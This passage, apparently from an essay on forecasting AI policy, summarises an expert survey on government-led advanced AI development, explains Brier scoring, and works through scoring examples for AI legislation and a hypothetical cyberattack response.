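Experts who see base rates still give wide ranges. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed six professional forecasters and five policy experts how past inventions such as the computer and the atomic bomb were developed. They then asked how likely it was that a project led by the US government would be the first to build very advanced AI, if someone in the country built it by 2035. The average answer was 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%, although both groups had seen the same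 history.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Some tournaments use the original version, which adds the scores for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2.

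The score encourages honest forecasts because, if an event has a 35% chance, stating 35% gives a better expected score than exaggerating or giving a number closer to 50%.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulates AI before 1 January 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and Congress passed no such law, so the crowd scored 0.0001. A forecaster who applied the 25% starting rate after the DeepSeek shock of January 2025 would have scored 0.0625. The crowd had an advantage because it made its last forecast when little time remained. The question's criteria also excluded the kinds of narrow law that Congress tends to pass quickly.

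A reader can check the table by scoring both the adjusted forecasts and the starting rates. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off fuel, the government opens an inquiry within three days and issues an order within 30 days, Congress passes nothing within a year, and no clear overreach appears within five years. The adjusted forecasts of 85%, 65%, 35% and 15% would have an average score of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the starting rates of 42%, 42%, 25% and 18%. Lower scores are better, so the multipliers would have helped in this case.

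One incident is weak evidence, however, because its four outcomes are closely linked. If the true chance of a statute were 35%, a forecaster who said 35% would need about 250 independent incidents to have a 95% chance of scoring better than one who said 25%. Telling an 85% forecast from a 42% forecast would take only about eight. Experience could therefore correct forecasts of a first official act within a week sooner than the others, while forecasts for statutes will remain mostly a matter of judgment for decades.
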